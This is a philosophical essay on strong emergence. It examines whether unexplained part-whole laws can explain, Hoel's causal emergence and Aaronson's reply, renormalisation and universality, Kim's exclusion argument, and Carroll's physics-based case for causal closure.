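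Interventionists look for a reliable pattern of change under manipulation. In the experiments with bromine and iodine, changing the constituent reliably changes the colour, so the constituent belongs in the explanation. One might object that the composition of a solid does not *cause* its colour, because the two exist at the same time. Kistler describes a similar relation, which he calls non-causal determination, between the electrons in a metal and its electrical conductivity. An interventionist could answer that combining silver with chlorine earlier caused a white solid to form. This is an ordinary causal explanation, and it doesn't require knowing what happens in between.

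Mechanists would reject the explanation, since it contains no steps by which silver and chlorine produce the colour. Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, wrote that anyone who denies that a whole's parts and organisation explain its properties advocates "a spooky form of emergence". Mechanists also rely on unexplained regularities. Their account of gas pressure includes a molecule rebounding from a wall, and at some point they have to take the forces behind the rebound as given. But such regularities cover small steps in a process, whereas a trans-ordinal law would link parts to whole in one step.

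For Friedman, a law's value depends on how much it covers. A law about silver chloride replaces separate facts about countless samples with one fact, which is some gain, but it accounts for nothing beyond silver chloride. The law about acids does better because it applies to many compounds. His account therefore makes explanation a matter of degree, and the laws that Broad called "unique and ultimate" rank near the bottom.

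### The dilemma

Critics now have to decide whether a trans-ordinal law counts as an explanatory link between parts and whole.

Suppose an unexplained law can link parts to wholes. Then silver chloride, as Broad understood it, is not strongly emergent in the sense used here, because such a law links its properties to its parts. In fact, nothing could be strongly emergent, because a strongly emergent property has to depend on the parts by some law, and that law would be a link. The critics would be right by definition, but the world could still be exactly as Broad described it, with basic laws about particular compounds that scientists use to explain things.

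If instead the law does not count because nothing explains it, the same objection applies to physics. As the example of the two taps showed, explaining a whole from its parts always requires a rule for combining them, and people learn such rules from experiment. The rule that forces add as vectors is so familiar that people overlook it, and Broad called it a "suppressed premise". If explanatory links could not rest on unexplained laws, there would be no such link even between a gas's molecules and its pressure.

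But critics have a better reason to deny that the trans-ordinal law links parts to wholes. Someone who asks why silver and chlorine always form a white solid is asking about a regularity, and the law is that same regularity. As Taylor argued about dispositions, a fact cannot explain itself. The laws of mechanics are equally unexplained, but they concern the motion of anything with mass and do not mention the pressure of gases, so physicists who derive that pressure from them explain one fact by another.

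Vintiadis mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that a sufficiently fundamental principle might be an exception, because it could explain itself by being one of its own instances. For example, a principle that all laws of a certain kind are true might itself be a law of that kind. This would not help with silver chloride, because a law about silver and chlorine is not itself a sample of silver chloride.

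This correction removes the second half of the dilemma. Critics can refuse to call the law a link without rejecting physics, and the kind of emergence Broad described is strong emergence after all. But the correction requires them to distinguish the question of why this sample is white, which the law answers, from the question of why all such samples are white, which nothing answers. Similarly, the law of gravity explains why a particular stone fell but not why masses attract. So if the stone's fall has a scientific explanation, it seems that the sample's colour does too, although no explanatory link connects its micro-state with its macro-state. That would make the critics' first premise false. To save it, they need to find a difference between the two laws that means only one of them can explain.

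### Few laws or many

One proposed difference is that the basic laws of physics are few, simple and general. J. J. C. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), considered the suggestion that laws connecting sensations with the brain might be new, as the laws of electricity once were. He was sure that physicists would discover further ultimate laws, but he expected them to relate simple constituents, such as basic particles. He could not believe in an ultimate law about configurations of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart admitted that this was largely a confession of faith.

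Some arithmetic shows why many people share it. In Newton's theory of gravity, a thousand particles form 499,500 pairs, and the same short formula gives the force between every pair:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vector addition then combines the forces. If chemistry had about 90 elements and each combination needed its own law, there would be 4,005 laws for pairs of elements and 117,480 for sets of three. Even more laws would be needed because the same atoms can form different compounds. Broad's example is acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in identical proportions but behave differently because the atoms are joined differently.

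A trans-ordinal law also has to specify the relation R, which is easy for silver chloride but would take an enormously long description for the exact arrangement of a brain. No two brains have exactly the same arrangement, so such a law might apply only once, and nobody could check it against a second case. To be testable, the law would have to concern some feature that many brains share. Smart's objection is therefore strongest against laws that nobody could discover anyway, because a law that scientists could discover would have to be more general than the ones he found incredible.

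Broad accepted that emergence would leave the world with "much less unity", but he thought the appeal of unity was largely aesthetic. The physics of his day was not entirely unified either, since it had two kinds of basic particle and treated gravity separately from electromagnetism. Vintiadis adds that if the world contains many brute facts, a theory that recognises only a few will be wrong, however elegant it is.

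These replies do not make a hundred thousand basic laws likely, since past success in replacing many laws with a few is a good reason to expect more. But the critics' first premise requires a difference in kind between laws that can explain and laws that cannot, and the number of laws is only a difference of degree. The law about silver chloride would explain a sample's colour equally well or badly whether it was one of ten such laws or one of a hundred thousand.

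### Whether every basic law must belong to physics

The philosopher Terence Horgan wrote in 1993 that a physicalist, who holds that everything is ultimately physical, should insist that all "unexplained explainers" are facts or laws within physics. Symons (2015), in *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability, and Strongly Emergent Properties*, takes this to be the central point of disagreement. Both sides accept that explanations stop somewhere, but they disagree about whether one can stop at a law of chemistry or psychology.

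Horgan's demand accurately describes what physicalists believe, but an emergentist needs a reason to accept it. Symons points out that physicalists usually appeal to the record of science. Daniel Stoljar, for example, compares physicalism with the theory of continental drift, which one can deny without contradicting oneself, though doing so conflicts with science. That makes the demand a conclusion from evidence, so it could not rule out contrary evidence in advance. A well-tested trans-ordinal law that resisted every attempt at derivation would count against it.

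The demand also depends on what "physics" means. If it means the theories physicists hold today, the demand is probably false, because physicists themselves expect to revise those theories. If it means whatever theories physicists eventually accept, the demand excludes nothing, because they might one day accept a basic law about silver chloride. Symons objects to physicalists who deal with awkward cases by adding new items to the list of fundamentals, since a list that can grow to include anything cannot be used to argue against emergence. A physicalist could avoid both problems by requiring basic laws to concern only small or simple things, but this requirement repeats Smart's expectation and needs the same support.

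### The principle of sufficient reason

A more ambitious objection is that there can be no brute facts about wholes, because everything has an explanation. But van Inwagen's argument shows that this principle of sufficient reason makes every truth necessary, a consequence philosophers call modal fatalism. If the principle were true, the number of planets and the result of yesterday's football match could no more have been different than the sum of two and two.

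Symons therefore keeps the principle only as a guide to inquiry that encourages scepticism about claims that a fact is brute. He argues that a researcher can doubt that a particular fact is brute without believing that every fact has an explanation, just as a person can disbelieve a neighbour's story of a miraculous cure without having much faith in the local doctors.

This defence is sound against anyone who thinks brute facts are irrational as such, but few physicalists think so. Someone who accepts the basic laws of physics as brute has already given up the unrestricted principle of sufficient reason and holds a narrower one, that every fact outside basic physics has an explanation that ends in basic physics. Van Inwagen's argument does not refute the narrower principle, because it depends on there being an explanation that covers even the basic facts of physics, which the narrower principle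 does not require. Horgan's demand therefore still stands even though the unrestricted principle fails.

Symons's second argument is against the physicalist's claim that physics could be complete. The inhabitants of a universe that endlessly expands from a Big Bang and collapses in a Big Crunch might have a theory that correctly predicts everything in the cycle. Yet the cycle might have begun in what Symons calls a transient, an earlier process that never repeats and that follows different laws. The inhabitants' theory would seem complete to them but would leave out something basic about reality. Since any set of basic laws might have arisen this way, he concludes that no one can use the apparent completeness of physics to rule out emergence.

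He is right that no theory can be guaranteed to leave nothing out. But the emergence in this example occurs over time, when one set of laws replaces another. Within each period, the parts of every whole might explain all of its properties. The earlier process might even explain the later laws, which would then not be brute. The argument makes it harder to be certain that physics is complete, but gives no reason to expect a law that ties certain arrangements of atoms to a new property.

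### Whether science could tell that a law is ultimate

Symons acknowledges that he has not made a positive case for emergentism. Broad came closer by looking at how scientists work. Chemistry became a large and reliable science long before anyone thought of electrons, and some of the people who advanced it scoffed at the idea that all elements consist of the same stuff. Like the physiologists of 1925, these chemists studied wholes rather than deducing their behaviour from the parts, and, as Broad put it, had to behave "as if" the wholes had emergent properties. He inferred that chemistry would have made the same progress even if no deeper explanation had been possible.

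The success of chemistry is strong evidence that science can use unexplained laws about parts and wholes, but it cannot be evidence that any of those laws is ultimate. If chemistry would have developed the same way whether or not its laws had a deeper explanation, its success does not favour either possibility.

The law that silver and chlorine form a white solid predicts the colour of the next sample. Calling the law ultimate adds only the prediction that every attempt to derive it will fail. That prediction looks doubtful here, because Kistler reports that chemists later deduced several of silver chloride's properties from laws about compounds of metals with chlorine and related elements, and then from still more general laws about the electrons in atoms. If "ultimate" means that current theory cannot derive the law, then what counts as emergent will change as theories change. If it means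 that no theory ever could, Kistler warns that the idea may be coherent but empty, with no reason to think that it applies to anything.

He adds that even within a single theory, it can be hard to say which laws are basic. Scientists can often formulate the same theory in different ways, so that an axiom in one version is a theorem in another. A defender of emergence could reply that an ultimate law about silver chloride would not follow from more general laws in any version. That seems the right test, but we can apply it only if we know the true general laws.

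Broad thought that looking for explanations in terms of parts was a useful working policy, because it makes people try their hardest and they learn a great deal about the details even when they fail. But he thought it could also tempt them to ignore or distort facts that do not fit. Natural piety can instead lead people to give up the search too early. A chemist who took the law about silver chloride to be ultimate in 1925 would have stopped looking for a derivation a year before Schrödinger published his equation. A chemist who followed Morgan's advice would have kept looking, and would have done the same experiments as a colleague who rejected emergence.

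## Explanations that leave out the parts

Most everyday explanations of wholes don't mention the parts. If a child asks why the water is hot, a parent can answer that someone turned on the hot tap. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives this example in *Now published*, a post on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, and notes that the tap, the water, its heat and the person are all described at the macro level. The parent gives no explanatory link from the water's micro-state to its heat. If scientists also explain things this way, the critics' first premise, which requires such a link, is false.

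### Explaining one macro-state by another

Two explanations of the same event can both be correct. Katie Robertson and Alastair Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. Lightning and a discarded match are rival explanations, since it is very unlikely that both started the fire. But lightning and climate change can both explain it, because lightning was part of the weather that day and climate change makes extreme weather more common. They add that most philosophers of explanation now think the best explanation need not be the most fundamental.

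In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) imagines a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the exact state of every particle in the room could predict the reading, but countless other micro-states would have produced the same one, as with the pressure of a gas. On the interventionist account, the explanation therefore includes the temperature but leaves out the exact arrangement of the particles.

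### Why different fluids behave alike near their critical points

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was puzzled that stable macro-level behaviour exists at all. *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* quotes him as writing that this behaviour has to supervene on a "buzzing, blooming confusion" of interactions among the parts. Physicists have solved one version of this puzzle.

Suppose a sealed flask contains a suitable amount of liquid with its vapour above it. As the flask warms, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at the critical temperature the difference disappears. This happens at about 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density is proportional to

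((T_c − T) / T_c)^β

The number β, called a critical exponent, is about 0.33 for both substances. Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference in density. Many other fluids have the same exponent, and so do some magnets as they lose their magnetism. Physicists call this agreement *universality*.

They explain it with a method called the renormalisation group, which repeats one procedure many times:

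1. Write down a formula for the energy of every possible arrangement of the molecules, including the strength and range of the forces between them.
2. Divide the fluid into small blocks and replace the details of each block with a summary, such as its average density.
3. Work out a formula for the energy of the blocks, and rescale all lengths so that the blocks are the size of the original units.
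4. Repeat the procedure on the blocks.

Each round changes the numbers in the formula. Most of them shrink, including those that distinguish water from carbon dioxide. If each round halves such a number, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. Physicists call these numbers irrelevant parameters, and *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) describes them as "washed out" by the repeated rescaling.

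A few numbers grow instead, such as the one that measures how far the fluid is from its critical temperature. At the critical temperature that number is zero, and the formulas for different fluids approach the same formula, called a *fixed point*, which another round would not change. The critical exponents depend only on how the growing numbers change near the fixed point, so fluids whose formulas approach the same fixed point have the same exponents.

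A simple calculation with random numbers shows how detail can drop out. Each round adds independent random numbers in pairs and rescales the sums to keep the same spread. This divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, by √2. After 20 rounds, each result combines about a million of the original numbers, and the skewness is about a thousandth of what it was. Dice, coins and most other sources of random numbers end up with the same bell-shaped curve. Molecules are harder to treat because they affect one another, but the reason for the similarity is much the same.

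### Batterman's argument against reduction

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that this explanation differs from an ordinary derivation from the parts. On the blog Rationally Speaking, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci quotes him asking why a derivation for one fluid should have any bearing on the derivation for another with very different molecules. Separate derivations for water and carbon dioxide might both give 0.33, but the match would look like a coincidence. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, hold that such patterns are explained by showing why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant.

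Batterman is right that a separate derivation for each fluid would not explain the match. But physicists show that the details are irrelevant by starting with the energy of the molecules and calculating what happens to the differences between fluids. One of Pigliucci's readers objected that this reduces the behaviour to a *subset* of the facts about the parts. Jeremy Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta likewise argue in *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) that universality is not a problem for reduction. In their view it is a case of multiple realisability, in which different underlying systems share a higher-level property, as gases with different micro-states can share a pressure.

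Batterman's case also relies on the fact that physicists usually calculate as if the fluid were infinitely large. They do this because the abrupt change at a critical point corresponds to a singularity, where some quantity in the equations jumps or becomes infinite. In a model with a finite number of molecules, the change is smooth, though it may be extremely steep. If the explanation were true only of an infinite fluid, the molecules in a real flask could not explain the change.

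Batterman does not go that far. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) quotes him as saying that the explanation needs "mathematical infinities" but not infinite real systems. Others doubt that it needs even those. *Explaining universality* argues that the key step need not involve infinite systems, and *Appearing Out of Nowhere* reaches a similar conclusion about the singularities. Even if Batterman is right, taking a limit is a way to work out what the laws for the molecules imply, and it adds nothing to those laws. Pigliucci's reader pointed out that deriving planetary orbits requires calculus, and asked whether this makes orbits emergent.

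*Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) defends Batterman's side and states that no finite lower-level description makes the shared behaviour "tractably available". But a derivation can exist even if it is intractable, meaning too difficult to carry out in practice.

### Causal emergence

The renormalisation group shows that most details of the micro-state don't affect the critical exponents, so scientists can ignore them. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) goes further and claims that a macro description can be *more* informative about causes than the most detailed micro description. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

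One of his examples is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. If it is in the eighth, it always stays there.

Hoel measures the strength of the causal connections by *effective information*. In an imagined experiment, an experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and observes the next state each time. Effective information is the average amount by which learning which state the experimenter chose reduces uncertainty about the next state. It is measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and m equally likely outcomes have log₂ m bits.

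For the eight states, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Before we learn the experimenter's choice, all eight next states are equally likely. The eighth has probability 1/8, and each of the others has probability 7/8 × 1/7, which is also 1/8. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
2. If we learn that the experimenter chose one of the first seven states, there are still seven equally likely outcomes, so log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain. If the choice was the eighth state, none remains. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits.
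3. The effective information is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven states as A and call the eighth B, then A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. An experimenter who chooses A and B equally often creates one bit of uncertainty about the next state, and learning the choice removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, nearly twice as much as before.

Hoel compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. Someone on a noisy telephone line can communicate more reliably by using fewer signals that are harder to confuse. Similarly, the macro description has only two states, but each has a predictable effect.

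### Aaronson's objection

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the gain is only "a normalization issue". Hoel's two figures describe different experiments, because the eighth state comes up one time in eight when the experimenter chooses equally among eight states, but half the time when the experimenter chooses equally between A and B.

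Calculating both figures for both experiments makes the objection clear:

| How often the experimenter chooses the eighth state | Eight separate states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.54 bits for eight states in the top row with the 1 bit for two groups in the bottom row. Within each row, grouping makes no difference. Aaronson argues more generally that anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state, so under the same distribution the micro-state is always at least as useful for prediction.

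Hoel answered on The Intrinsic Perspective that using the same distribution for both descriptions leads to absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of micro-states that correspond to each. Experimenters instead put the switch up half the time and down half the time, as a medical trial might give half the patients a drug and half a placebo.

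This is a good reason to use equal weights for the switch. But it does not show that the micro description omits anything about that experiment, because the eight states also give 1 bit when the experimenter chooses the eighth state half the time. Hoel conceded that a stronger criticism would be to ask why effective information is the right measure of causation, since nobody has proved that it is the only suitable one.

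Eberhardt and Lee identify another problem with Hoel's method in *Causal Emergence* (2022). The method can group states that have different effects, and it defines the group's effect as their average. They compare this with total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. If the two had opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising total cholesterol would depend on which one went up, and an average would hide this. Physicists studying fluids near their critical points, by contrast, can show that the differences they ignore have almost no effect on the exponents.

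### Hoel's later theory

Hoel has since acknowledged "holes and flaws" in the original mathematics. His 2026 version starts from two simpler ideas. A cause is *sufficient* to the degree that it makes its effect likely, and *necessary* to the degree that the effect would be unlikely without it. The form of this version closest to the original theory divides effective information by its maximum, which is log₂ n for n states. The eight states score 0.54/3 = 0.18, and the two groups score 1/1 = 1.

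This version is less vulnerable to Aaronson's objection. Suppose the experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight under both descriptions. Each description then gives 0.54 bits, but the eight states score 0.54/3 = 0.18 and the two groups score 0.54/1 = 0.54, so the gain no longer depends on comparing different experiments. *Consilience in Causation*, published in 2025, also reports similar gains in more than a dozen measures of causation, which partly answers the worry that the result depends on the choice of measure.

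The grouping produces this gain by removing distinctions among the first seven states that made no difference, so the remaining distinctions are more reliable on average. It adds no information about what will happen next. The gain helps a scientist choose a description, but it does not mean that the whole does something its parts do not account for.

Hoel accepts that the gain disappears if each micro-state leads with certainty to a different next state. The exact micro-states of an isolated gas behave this way in classical mechanics. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, treats the pressure and temperature of a gas as a typical case of causal emergence, but it does so by describing molecular collisions as random. Hoel replies that a model without uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, and that most causal models in science are not like that.

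### Omitting a link that exists

Hoel does not present his theory as a defence of strong emergence. He accepts supervenience, and writes that causal emergence can occur even when macro descriptions are "fully reducible to their microscales". Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concluded that the original theory supports a claim about explanation and not about new causal powers. Changing the macro-state requires changing the micro-state, and in principle the lower level allows the same predictions. In the example, the behaviour of the parts explains why the whole always goes from A to A, since each of the seven states leads only to one of those seven.

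The same is true of the other examples. Plumbing and physics connect turning the tap with the motion of water molecules, and the renormalisation group connects the forces between molecules with the critical exponents. Aaronson says he scratched his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics. He also thinks that the particles in his nose and their laws determine what it does, at least up to probabilities, and that "a vast network of intervening mechanisms" connects the two descriptions. He sees no conflict, because he can leave those mechanisms out of an explanation without denying that they exist.

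These cases refute the critics' first premise as worded, because people can explain a macro-state without giving a link from the micro-state. But none of them is an explanation of a macro-state that *lacks* such a link. Critics can therefore fall back on a weaker premise:

*A macro-state has a scientific explanation only if an explanatory link from the micro-state exists, whether or not anyone states it.*

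This and the definition of strong emergence still imply that no strongly emergent macro-state has a scientific explanation. Scientists may still cite such a state to explain something else, provided that what they explain is linked to its own micro-state.

All the examples are compatible with the weaker premise, but do not prove it. Robertson and Wilson report that many philosophers accept that higher-level physical phenomena are reducible in principle, whereas Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré argue that there is no evidence for this and some against it. Even if a link always exists, it might not be what makes a macro-level explanation work.

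Before the kinetic theory, someone who knew only that heating a trapped gas raises its pressure could have explained why a sealed tin bursts in a fire. The theory improves the explanation by showing why the pressure rises and when the simple gas law fails, such as when the molecules are crowded together. But even if the connection between molecules and pressure had turned out to be brute, heating the tin would still have burst it and keeping it cool would still have prevented the burst, which would be enough for an interventionist but not for a mechanist.

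## Whether strong emergence conflicts with physics

Suppose again that thirst strongly emerges from a brain state and makes a person reach for a glass of water. The person's arm is made of atoms, and physicists have well-tested laws for how atoms move. If those laws already account for the arm's movement, there is nothing left for the thirst to cause. Some critics conclude that strong emergence does not occur, whether or not it could feature in a scientific explanation.

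### The exclusion argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who restated it in *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* (2006). It depends on *causal closure*, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Applied to thirst, it goes as follows:

1. The thirst, a property of the whole brain, seems to cause the arm to move, which is a physical event.
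2. By causal closure, the movement already has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state from which the thirst emerges.
3. The thirst is therefore redundant, unless it is identical to the physical cause or closure is false.

The movement might have two sufficient causes, as when two rocks hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Kim finds it highly implausible that this happens every time someone acts because of an emergent property. It would also disappoint emergentists, who want such properties to cause things that would not have happened without them.

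Even if thirst causes only other mental states, such as a desire to drink, it must still affect the brain. The desire also emerges from a brain state, and that brain state guarantees the desire whatever came before it. The thirst can therefore produce the desire only by producing the brain state. Kim points out that people take ibuprofen for pain because relieving the pain requires changing the underlying neural state. An emergent property that causes anything must therefore exert *downward causation*, in which a property of a whole affects the parts of that whole.

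Wilson divides the problem into six premises that cannot all be true. Each has opponents:

| Premise, applied to thirst | View that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Thirst depends on a brain state | Substance dualism |
| Thirst and the brain state are both real | Eliminativism |
| Thirst has effects | Epiphenomenalism |
| Thirst is not the same thing as the brain state | Reductive physicalism |
| Every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Strong emergentism |
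| Effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes | Non-reductive physicalism |

Non-reductive physicalists accept that the thirst and the brain state both cause the reaching, but deny that this resembles two rocks hitting a window. The pressure of a gas and its molecules both push a piston, and nobody thinks that the piston gets pushed twice. This reply works only if the thirst has no power that the brain state lacks, so someone who thinks that thirst has new powers cannot use it.

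### What a sufficient physical cause is

Kim counts the brain state as a sufficient cause of the reaching because it guarantees the thirst. A strong emergentist can accept this, but on Broad's view the brain state guarantees the thirst only because of a trans-ordinal law. The brain state is then sufficient for the reaching given all the laws of nature, but perhaps not given only the laws that govern its atoms everywhere else.

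In the modified Game of Life, which has an extra rule for one large pattern, every event has a sufficient cause among the cells, but Conway's two rules do not predict every event. Closure conflicts with new powers only if it means that the laws that hold for the parts in simple systems are also enough in complicated ones.

The word "sufficient" causes another difficulty. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the basic laws involve chance, so no earlier state guarantees what happens next. Miller, in *Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence*, notes that this is unrelated to emergence and prefers an earlier formulation by Wilson that omits the word. For events that involve chance, closure can be the claim that physical causes and laws fix the probabilities.

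### Whether a whole can act on its own parts

In a 1999 paper, Kim also argued that some downward causation would be circular. Suppose a brain is thirsty now partly because a certain neuron is firing now, and the thirst makes that neuron fire now. The thirst would have to exist already to make the neuron fire, but it could not exist until the neuron was firing.

There is no circularity if the effect comes later. Thirst could make the neuron fire a tenth of a second from now, and Kim accepted that this is coherent. He objected that the later firing already has a physical cause, so his case against it depends on the exclusion argument.

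Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, argue that downward causation is coherent. On their view, a single event can be an instance of both a mental and a physical property, so the two are not rival causes. This allows for mental causes, but it does not by itself imply that any neuron behaves differently from how physics predicts.

### The argument from quantum field theory

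Closure is a general thesis that philosophers often take for granted. The physicist Sean Carroll argues for it from a particular theory, which he calls the "Core Theory" in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. This theory combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, restricted to places where gravity is weak. It describes the world as a set of fields, which have values at every point in space, and treats particles such as electrons as small vibrations in those fields.

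One equation determines how the fields in a brain will evolve, given a complete description of them, except in quantum measurement, where the theory gives only probabilities. Carroll and Parola conclude that if consciousness were strongly emergent, the theory's predictions about electrons in a brain would be wrong.

Nobody has calculated what the Core Theory predicts for a whole brain, so Carroll needs reasons to think that it applies there. One is that the particles in a brain exchange little energy. A theory of this type should hold whenever particles exchange less energy than some limit. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². For those reactions to exceed the limit, physicists would have to be wrong about it by a factor of more than a billion.

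Another reason is *locality*. In the theory, a field at one point responds only to the fields at that point and to how they are changing there. An electron therefore obeys the same equation in a rock and in a brain, and the rest of the brain can affect it only by changing the fields where the electron is.

Carroll also considers whether the theory might fail when too many particles come together. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, but they are sparse by the standards of particle physics. The electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in the field, is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. A brain divided into cubes with sides of that length would contain roughly 10³² cubes, with less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

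### Adding laws without breaking any

In his blog post *Downward Causation*, Carroll compares the exclusion argument to a closed set of equations. For example, x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 have only one solution, x = 7 and y = 3. A third equation either follows from these two and adds nothing, or contradicts them. Similarly, if the equations for the particles already fix what the particles do, a law about the whole brain is either redundant or inconsistent with them.

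Some emergentists hope to avoid this choice by holding that emergent laws complement the laws of physics without overriding them, as the physicist Paul Davies explains in *The problem of what exists*. This is possible only if the laws of physics do not fully determine what happens.

Quantum theory leaves individual outcomes to chance but specifies their probabilities, so a strongly emergent property that changed those probabilities would conflict with the theory. Suppose the theory gives a certain channel in a nerve cell a 50% chance of opening. If a strongly emergent desire to raise an arm makes the channel open every time, the theory's prediction is wrong for brains with that desire. Carroll accepts that someone could propose a new rule for the probabilities inside brains, but he calls this a "wild modification" of physics rather than a loophole.

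Downward causation is less troubling when the parts are themselves complicated. Carroll gives the example of bacteria that switch genes on or off depending on how many other bacteria are nearby. They can do this because they have internal machinery that detects chemical signals from their neighbours. As far as anyone knows, an electron has no internal parts that could detect that it is in a brain.

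Carroll calls strong emergence "entirely incompatible" with this kind of field theory. But he concedes that experiments usually involve only a few particles at a time, so they do not necessarily rule out laws that take effect only in complicated systems. An electron's charge, for example, might depend slightly on how much information the matter around it was processing. Anyone who proposes such a law would have to say how to measure the amount of information being processed, and whether energy is still conserved when the charge changes. The argument therefore shows that strong emergence would require revising the theory and answering such questions, but does not prove that doing so would be unreasonable.

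### Detectable effects or no effects

Carroll says in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that any theory of consciousness must either keep the Core Theory's account of how matter behaves or change it. Anyone who proposes a strongly emergent property faces the same choice.

If a strongly emergent property changes how a system's parts move, the Core Theory makes false predictions about their motion. An experiment could in principle detect the error, but none has.

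If the property does not affect the parts, it is consistent with physics, but no instrument could detect it. It would not affect what people say either, so when someone says "I am in pain," the atoms in their lips and tongue move just as they would have without the pain. Carroll infers that such a report is no evidence of anything beyond the physical. Philosophers who think that people know their own experiences directly, rather than through reports, reject that inference.

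Many macro-states must have physical effects. Dissolving, like breathing, is a movement of atoms, so laws that determine where the atoms go also determine whether salt dissolves. Kim generalises this to any property we can define by its causes and effects. Suppose "pain" simply meant a state that tissue damage causes and that causes avoidance. Once neuroscientists had found the brain state that fits this description, they could derive from facts about brains and behaviour that someone was in pain.

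If closure holds, a property can be strongly emergent only if no such definition captures it. This excludes Broad's examples from chemistry and physiology. It may not exclude experience, since Kim doubted that anyone can define pain and other sensations this way.

### Giving up closure

Wilson accepts that strong emergence, which she defines as involving new powers, requires closure to be false. The arm's movement does not have two competing causes if only the thirst has the power to produce it, or if the brain state has that power only because the thirst does.

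She denies that this conflicts with the general laws of physics. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, but does not list the forces. Schrödinger's equation likewise does not specify which energies go into it. A new interaction that appeared only in sufficiently complicated systems would add to the forces or energies without changing either equation. That is true, but the Core Theory includes a list of interactions as well as the equations, so its predictions for those systems would still be wrong.

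Wilson cites beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron, as a precedent. Early in the twentieth century, physicists found that the electrons usually carried away less energy than the nucleus had lost. They eventually explained the gap with an unseen particle, the neutrino, and a new force, the weak interaction. Since a nucleus is complex, Wilson thinks physicists have already shown they are willing to accept new interactions in complex things, and that similar experiments could reveal strong emergence.

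Beta decay shows how a new interaction could be discovered, but it is a poor precedent for one that exists only in complicated wholes, because the weak interaction also makes muons decay, and muons have no known parts. Wilson herself finds little present support for strong emergence in complex systems without minds. She does argue that free will is strongly emergent, but nobody has measured a departure from known physics in the brain of a person making a choice.

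The physicist George Ellis also rejects closure, though for a different reason. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that closure holds in biology and engineering only when other things are equal. A cell is open to influences from elsewhere in the body, so nobody could predict its behavior from its own molecules alone. But those influences are physical too. Closure applies to the physical world as a whole, so it does not require each part to be isolated from the rest.

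### Keeping closure

Miller argues that Lonergan's account of emergence needs no exception to closure. For hydrogen burning to form water, he accepts that the earlier physical state causes the later physical state, and that the later chemical state depends on the later physical one. But he denies that the earlier physical state causes the later *chemical* state, because he thinks the earlier chemical state explains it better.

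The chemical state does not cause the later physical state either. The reaction guarantees that water forms, but only the detailed physical history determines which isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen end up in a given molecule. The account therefore involves no downward causation, and no event has two competing causes.

On his account, the new chemical powers never make a particle move differently from how physics predicts, whether or not the arrangement of particles is enough to produce water. The account avoids a conflict with physics because it is a view about which state counts as the cause, and no experiment could decide between it and a rival view that agreed about the particles.

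### The evidence for closure

The critics' case depends on how well anyone has tested closure in complicated systems. In *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, the physicist Barbara Drossel (2019) argues that the belief that basic laws govern everything seems to be "rooted more in a metaphysical commitment" than in evidence. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, similarly writes that there is "virtually no direct evidence" whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings, since very few fundamental physics experiments take place inside them.

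There is some evidence that known physics holds in living people. Around 1900, the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about 1%. This counts against a large hidden source of energy in living people, but not against a force that conserves energy. Magnetic resonance imaging provides a more precise check. In a scanner, hydrogen nuclei respond to radio waves at a frequency that depends on the magnetic field, and this frequency is the same in an awake person's brain as in a bottle of water to within a few parts per million. The magnetism of those nuclei therefore does not change much in a conscious brain, although a weak force on the electrons in certain neurons could still have escaped notice.

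Most of the support for closure is indirect. The Core Theory has passed every laboratory test at the relevant energies, and nothing in it would make it fail in a brain. This is good evidence, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an exception. But applying these results to brains means extrapolating from simple systems to complicated ones, and strong emergentists deny that such extrapolations always succeed.

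### Measurements that would count against it

Page describes one possible measurement. He supposes that each experience corresponds to a joint quantum property of many atoms across some region of the brain. If that property also affected how the atoms behaved, this would violate locality, and a signal might cross the region instantly instead of at the speed of light.

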